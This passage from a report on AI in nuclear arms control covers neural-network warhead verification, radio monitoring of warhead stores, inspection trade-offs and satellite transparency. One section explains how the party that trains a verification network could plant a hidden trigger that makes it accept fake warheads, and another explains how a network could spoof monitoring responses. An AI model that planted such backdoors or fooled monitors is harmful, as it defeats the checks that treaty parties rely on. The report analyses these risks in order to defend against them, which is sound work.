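| Network without a template (Lyu and colleagues) | Simulation | No error rate given |

Simulation is a particularly weak test when the same physics program produces both the training and test examples. An error in the program would affect both, and the network would still appear to work. A host could try a network on its own warheads in secret, but other states would have to trust the result it reported.

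### Who trains the model

If the host trained the network, it could add a hidden trigger that makes the network accept a fake warhead. In the Chinese scheme, the pattern of rods would be convenient for this because the host chooses it. If the network accepted any object when ten particular holes were filled and ten others were empty, a random pattern would match about once in 1.6 million tests (0.6¹⁰ × 0.4¹⁰), so ordinary testing would almost certainly miss the trigger. Choosing which holes to fill by a lottery that neither side could control would make this trigger nearly useless, but others might remain.

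An inspector who trained the network would need the host's design data or would have to guess. Turturica and Iancu propose giving control of the network to an independent authority that receives only encrypted measurements. Both sides could run only a limited number of tests, because a host with unlimited access could search for readings that fool the network. The researchers expect few of those readings to match an object anyone could build, but have not tested this.

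Under Lyu and colleagues' plan, the host declares data about its nuclear material, and both sides then jointly run the simulations, train the network and seal it. The declaration is the weak point, because detailed data would reveal secrets, while vague data might leave the network unable to recognise the real design. Some of the designs Lyu and colleagues used in their own tests are classified, so a foreign partner could not repeat those tests.

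A safer procedure would start from public information:

1. Both sides agree on a program that generates simulated warheads and fakes. Each supplies some of the random numbers that drive it, so neither can choose the examples.
2. Each side trains the network separately with the same code. If their computers are set up identically, the two copies should have the same cryptographic fingerprint.
3. Each side tests the network on fakes that it has not shown the other.
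4. They load the network onto a device that both have checked and seal it. It displays one answer, and the host then destroys its memory.

The weights could not contain the host's secrets, because the training data would not include them. However, the host's real warheads may be unlike any of the public designs. If a genuine warhead failed in a private trial, the host would have to ask for a wider range of examples without explaining why. The inspector could not tell whether the request was honest or meant to help a fake pass.

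The host also needs to check that the inspector's device isn't rigged to steal secrets. Kowitt and colleagues suggest that the inspector supply several copies and let the host take apart all but two. They put the chance of missing a malicious copy at 2 ÷ [n(n − 1)], or about 2% for ten copies. This formula applies if the inspector needs both remaining copies to be rigged. If one rigged copy were enough, it would escape being taken apart 20% of the time with ten copies.

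The inspector must also know that the host has not altered the equipment. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* describes neutron detectors with a unique optical pattern that the inspector records beforehand, so the host cannot swap them. In *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, Li and Vavrek (2026) detected tampering with one detector by comparing its responses with a baseline from another. Neither method would find a trigger that the trainer of a neural network had planted in it.

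A network that connected 1,024 detectors to just 100 artificial neurons would have over 100,000 weights, and nobody could interpret them one by one. Kowitt and colleagues, by contrast, compare a single ratio. For now, a fixed comparison with a template therefore seems the better way to decide whether a warhead is genuine, even if it needs more careful positioning and a new template for each design.

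### Watching a sealed store

After confirming a warhead, inspectors would want to know that nobody had since removed it. According to *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues, 2023), stored warheads make up about 70% of the world's total, and no existing agreement covers them. Hosts are unlikely to allow cameras in their bunkers, so the researchers used radio waves instead.

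The waves bounce off the walls and contents of a room, producing a pattern that changes if anything moves. The inspector installs a set of small rotating mirrors, records the patterns for a secret list of mirror positions, and leaves. Later the inspector sends the host one position at a time, and the host must quickly return the matching pattern, which should be possible only if the room has not changed.

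The experiment used a steel shipping container holding empty drums and 20 mirrors. The patterns stayed recognisable over four weeks. Moving a drum by 1 mm detectably changed the pattern, and moving it by 7.5 mm changed the pattern as much as removing it. The mirrors had at least 10¹⁸ distinguishable settings, far too many for the host to record every answer in advance.

A host could use machine learning to cheat by training a neural network to predict the patterns, then emptying the room and using the network to supply false answers. Tobisch and colleagues trained networks on up to 1.28 million recorded settings, but none could fool the inspector with 16 or more mirrors in use. From the rate of improvement, they estimated that training on about 11 million recordings would defeat a system with 20 mirrors.

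At 0.4 seconds per recording, a host that could operate the equipment continuously would collect 11 million recordings in about eight weeks. That is short compared with the life of a treaty, and a better network might need less data. Using more mirrors or slower ones would help. If the mirrors could change position only once a minute, collecting the same number of recordings would take 21 years.

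Later work, including *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), has applied similar ideas to other equipment, but no test in a real weapons store appears to be public. A working store would be harder to monitor than a container of empty drums because crews have to enter it to maintain the warheads. Each visit would change the radio pattern, and an inspector would have to return to record a new one. The method therefore suits warheads awaiting dismantlement better than those still in service.

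## When monitoring data can also guide an attack

A radio system that shows a warhead has not left its bunker also confirms where an attacker could find it. Most monitoring creates this problem to some degree, because evidence that a state is keeping an agreement also reveals something about its forces. How much an attacker gains depends mainly on whether the information is new and how long it stays true.

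### Why states refuse inspections

Arms control agreements are rare, even though they could let two rivals keep the same balance of power for less money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse to let inspectors go wherever they like because such access would also expose their military weaknesses. They consider the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because unrestricted inspections could remove that fear.

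In their model, one state could secretly build new weapons and the other tries to find out. The monitoring state needs a high enough chance of detecting a violation to deter one. The monitored state needs to be sure that its rival will not learn so much that attacking becomes more attractive than keeping the agreement. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future payoffs, monitoring deters cheating if:

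(s + d × (1 − s)) × reward ≥ s × gain − cost

Here *s* is the chance that a secret programme produces weapons in a given period, and *d* is the chance that monitors detect the programme if it has not produced any. The reward is what the agreement offers for compliance, and a state that cheats loses it once monitors find the programme or the weapons appear. The gain is the value of the new weapons, and the cost is that of the programme.

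Suppose, in invented units, that *s* is 10%, the reward is 10, the gain is 50 and the cost is 1. Monitors then need at least a one in three chance of detecting the programme. If the weapons were worth 80, they would need at least a two in three chance. Suppose also that any access giving more than a one in two chance of detection would reveal enough to make an attack tempting. The two states could then agree to ban the less valuable weapon but not the more valuable one. If access revealed nothing else of military use, they could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

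Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, since a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it. They failed to set limits on air and land forces, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed that some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low, a shortage one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

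Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at the office responsible for Saddam Hussein's personal security. That office also had to hide the weapons programmes, so inspectors could not investigate them without learning how to reach Saddam. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. They had reason to worry, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

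*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article about possible agreements to limit AI training, describes how in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

Iraq is the most convincing of these cases because the recordings show what its leader feared. But a few selected cases cannot show that the trade-off is the main obstacle everywhere. In a 2026 book, Vaynman also stresses domestic politics, arguing that uncertainty after a leadership change or social unrest can make rivals more willing to sign an agreement.

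### How satellites and AI change the trade-off

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) argues that whether better monitoring technology makes arms control agreements easier to reach depends on three things: how much a state can see without its rival's help, whether it can prove that it collects only what the agreement allows, and how the technology affects concealment.

She expects small satellites to make agreements more likely. They can already photograph a rival's bases from outside its territory, so using the same images to check a treaty exposes nothing new.

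AI also helps a state monitor its rival from a distance. But Vaynman concludes that AI will make agreements less likely overall, because a state could not easily prove what its software was doing with data from inspections. An inspector can look around and remember what he sees, but everyone knows roughly what human eyes can do. A fixed camera is easier to control because both sides can agree on where it points and how sharp its pictures are. To give similar reassurance about an AI program, the monitoring state might have to reveal how the program works, which could expose its other military software.

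AI also makes it harder for the monitored state to know what to hide. A delivery schedule or a pattern of power use may look harmless until software combines it with other records. Daley adds that a state must consider what a rival could infer from stored data with future systems as well as present ones. Image classifiers have become more reliable since Vaynman wrote in 2021, which strengthens this part of her argument.

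The safer approach is to limit the data shared under a treaty. Keeping AI out of the treaty would not solve the problem, because a rival could still run its own software on any data it received. Vaynman suggests that rivals could also develop a monitoring program together, so that both understood its limits. Working together could reassure them about that program, but not about what either side did with copies of the data.

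### Silos, launchers, submarines and warhead stores

Silos are the easiest case because confirming a silo's position today gives an attacker almost no new information. They stay in one place and are easy to recognize. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that, for weapons technology in general, it matters whether others can tell a military object from a civilian one. Biotechnology equipment can make vaccines or weapons, but few people would mistake a missile silo for anything else. American satellites had photographed all 25 Soviet ICBM complexes by June 1964, according to a history that Morić quotes.

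The contents of a silo can still be a valuable secret. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* mentions speculation that China may be playing a "shell game", in which rivals cannot tell which of its silos hold missiles. If China had 100 missiles spread among 320 silos, an attacker assigning two warheads to each target would need 640 warheads to attack every silo, but only 200 if it knew which ones were loaded.

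Opening a small random sample would protect most of this secret. If China opened 18 of the 320 silos for a satellite, about 12 would probably be empty, so an attacker would need about 25 fewer warheads. China could also move missiles afterwards. The sample would still give an estimate of the total number of missiles, with a typical error of about 35. This would reassure a rival that feared all 320 silos were full, although China might want to hide the total too.

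Mobile launchers, which survive by hiding, are much more sensitive. Verifying a treaty usually requires knowing only how many exist, and crews can show them at a garrison whose position is already known. However, a count that is safe to share once a year could be dangerous to share every day. If the garrisons held 120 launchers on Monday and 96 on Tuesday, a rival would know that 24 had left. Over several months, it could learn when most launchers were usually in garrison and plan an attack for such a day.

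Submarines in port resemble launchers in a garrison. A satellite photograph of an open missile hatch doesn't capture the sounds that would help an attacker find the submarine at sea. The date of departure is more useful to an attacker, but only briefly. If a submarine heads for open water at 10 km/h, it could be anywhere within an area of about 180,000 square kilometres after a day and nearly 9 million after a week. Rivals already watch these ports by satellite, so an agreed photograph of the hatches adds little to the danger.

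Warhead stores are harder to judge. Their buildings do not move, but monitoring their traffic could reveal guard routines or when a convoy is on the road. Morić suggests that continuous monitoring could verify an agreement to keep warheads apart from their missiles, by showing that nobody had secretly moved them. The better this monitoring worked, the more certain an attacker could be that destroying a few buildings would disarm the country. A state could accept this risk if it relied on its submarines and stored only the rest of its arsenal, but not if all its warheads were in store.

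### Revealing less

A treaty violation that matters usually develops over weeks or months, whereas an attacker needs to know where a mobile launcher is within minutes. Delaying the release of data can therefore protect launchers at little cost to verification. In the earlier example of a launcher driving at 40 km/h, an older sighting quickly becomes useless for aiming:

| Age of the sighting | Warheads needed if the launcher keeps driving | Warheads needed if it drives a quarter of the time |
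|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | about 44 | about 3 |
| 6 hours | about 7,300 | about 460 |
| 24 hours | about 106,000 | about 6,600 |

Delaying the release of monitoring data doesn't protect information that stays true, such as the location of a tunnel. Software could also analyze months of old sightings to identify which roads and hiding places crews prefer. The host would need to release totals instead of routes, or let crews change their habits before old data became public.

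Limiting image resolution works when the treaty concerns large objects, because a picture sharp enough to count trucks in a garrison need not show details of their equipment. It works less well for an open silo, where it may take the sharpest images to show whether a missile is inside.

Agreed viewing times let crews show a launcher and then drive it away before an attack could arrive. The notice before each viewing must be long enough to protect secrets but too short to hide a violation. A fixed schedule would be dangerous in a crisis, when a state might have to choose between exposing its launchers and appearing to cheat. The agreement could let each side postpone a few viewings a year and hold replacements soon afterwards.

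A system that reported only a count would reveal even less. Cameras at a garrison could feed a sealed computer that reported the number of launchers and discarded the pictures, much as an information barrier hides measurements of a warhead. It would be safer still to report only whether the number was within the limit, so that nobody could follow daily changes. But if the computer reported a violation, the accused state would demand evidence. Instead of discarding the pictures, the host could keep them under a joint seal and give the other side a cryptographic fingerprint of each one. In a dispute, the two sides could open the pictures and use the fingerprints to check whether anyone had altered them.

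The INF Treaty of 1987 used a simple version of this idea. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile site, then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. The negotiators settled on more limited access, including a sensor at one Soviet factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Some violations might have gone undetected, but both governments thought that risk acceptable.

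A neutral body could also hold the data and report only whether a state was complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could in principle remove the trade-off altogether, but both sides would have to trust the body. The CIA's infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why they might not trust it.

Delayed release and sealed processing can work only when the host or a neutral body controls the images, as with cameras on the ground. A rival's own satellites deliver full images to the rival immediately. Under Morić and Korda's silo-opening plan, the host would therefore protect itself mainly by controlling when it opens a silo door and what it covers.

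### Constant observation, with or without a treaty

Satellites may soon observe the ground almost continuously. *Capabilities of Commercial Satellite Earth Observation Systems and Applications for Nuclear Verification* (Morić, 2022) lists 300 optical and radar systems that were operating in September 2021. It estimates that commercial radar satellites with a resolution of 5 metres could observe an average place in the northern hemisphere at least every two hours, and optical satellites every six hours.

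In *Nuclear Stability in a World with Overhead Transparency* (2023), Morić examined how such coverage would affect stability. In his slides on the subject, he argues that secrecy is itself dangerous because it leads governments to plan for the worst. In the 1950s, for example, the Soviet Union made its bomber force look larger by flying the same aircraft past twice at an air show, and the United States, afraid of falling behind, increased its military spending. Satellite images later showed that the Soviet missile force was much weaker than Americans had feared.

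Those images reduced American fears but exposed a Soviet weakness, which Morić connects to the Cuban Missile Crisis. They did not produce arms control by themselves. He writes that satellites made verification possible once political conditions had changed.

Morić thinks satellites may soon be able to locate mobile launchers, but he considers survivability a matter of degree. Like Lalwani and Winter-Levy, he doubts that an attacker could destroy every weapon at once, and even a small chance of retaliation could deter an attack. He thinks the greater danger is a war that begins through miscalculation. States that respond to visibility with more secrecy and more weapons would increase that danger, so he wants them to accept this visibility and agree on norms that prevent an arms race.

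His argument is strongest for the United States and Russia, whose arsenals are too large and varied for either to destroy the other's. A country with a few dozen launchers has less reason to accept being watched. He also relies on rational leaders not starting a nuclear war, which is in tension with his warning that emotion and misjudgement are the main danger. He recognises that states might respond to visibility by adopting launch on warning or bringing AI into nuclear decisions.

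A state has more reason to accept being observed if it will be seen anyway. No treaty required China to reveal the silos that independent analysts found in 2021, and US Strategic Command quickly confirmed the findings, according to an article from Carnegie Corporation of New York. Good Authority points out that private organisations, rather than leaders in Beijing or Washington, decided when the public would learn about the silos.

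An agreement therefore adds risk only if it reveals more than satellites already show. Disclosing a silo's location would reveal almost nothing new, but disclosing what is inside it or a launcher's daily position could still reveal a great deal. Publicity can also make a crisis harder to settle. Morić warns that commercial images may increase public pressure and leave leaders less room for a face-saving compromise. In *The Space-Nuclear Nexus and the U.S. Private Sector*, Ayala Arboleda concludes that private companies' involvement is neither inherently stabilising nor destabilising and calls for better governance. Governments could, for example, agree with satellite companies to delay public images of dispersed launchers during a crisis, though companies in other countries might still publish them.

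### The nine cases compared

The trade-off mainly affects efforts to find and count weapons. In the other cases, the larger concerns are how AI affects the time leaders have to decide and how heavily states rely on nuclear weapons.

| Case | Effect on decision time | Effect on reliance on nuclear weapons | Value for verification | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in missile early warning | Could add a few minutes, unless commanders expect faster answers | Could make launch on warning more attractive if leaders trust the alerts | Little | Good on past false alarms; weak on how crews would use AI |
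| Automated retaliation | Could let leaders wait for proof of an attack | Could encourage nuclear threats | None; rivals could hardly tell whether the system was on | Good on Perimeter's design; mixed on automated threats |
| AI in command and control | Little gain in a sudden attack, more in a long crisis | Unclear; could offer more limited nuclear options | Little | Weak; mostly official statements and reports of planned uses |
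| Language models in simulated crises | Not measured; one model escalated more in games with deadlines | Frequent nuclear use in one game, very little in single questions | Little; advice on treaties was inconsistent | Moderate on model behaviour; weak on real decisions |
| Finding mobile missiles and submarines | Could shorten it if states fear losing their forces | Could increase it, especially for small arsenals | High for counting launchers, but the same data could help an attacker | Good on technical limits; weak on whether states have responded |
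| Pledges of human control | None by themselves | Might discourage automated threats | Very low; software is secret and easy to change | Strong on wording; weak on practice |
| Counting missiles by satellite | Indirect; a ban on interfering with satellites would also protect early warning | Could reduce planning for the worst case | High for launchers, lower for warheads | Moderate; AI demonstrated at one air base without error rates |
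| Test-ban monitoring and safeguards | No direct effect | Could support limits on new weapons | High, if people can check the findings | Strong for NET-VISA; weaker for neural networks |
| Confirming warheads | No direct effect | Could make agreed reductions easier | Potentially high for dismantlement | Weak; AI methods tested only on simulated or notional warheads |
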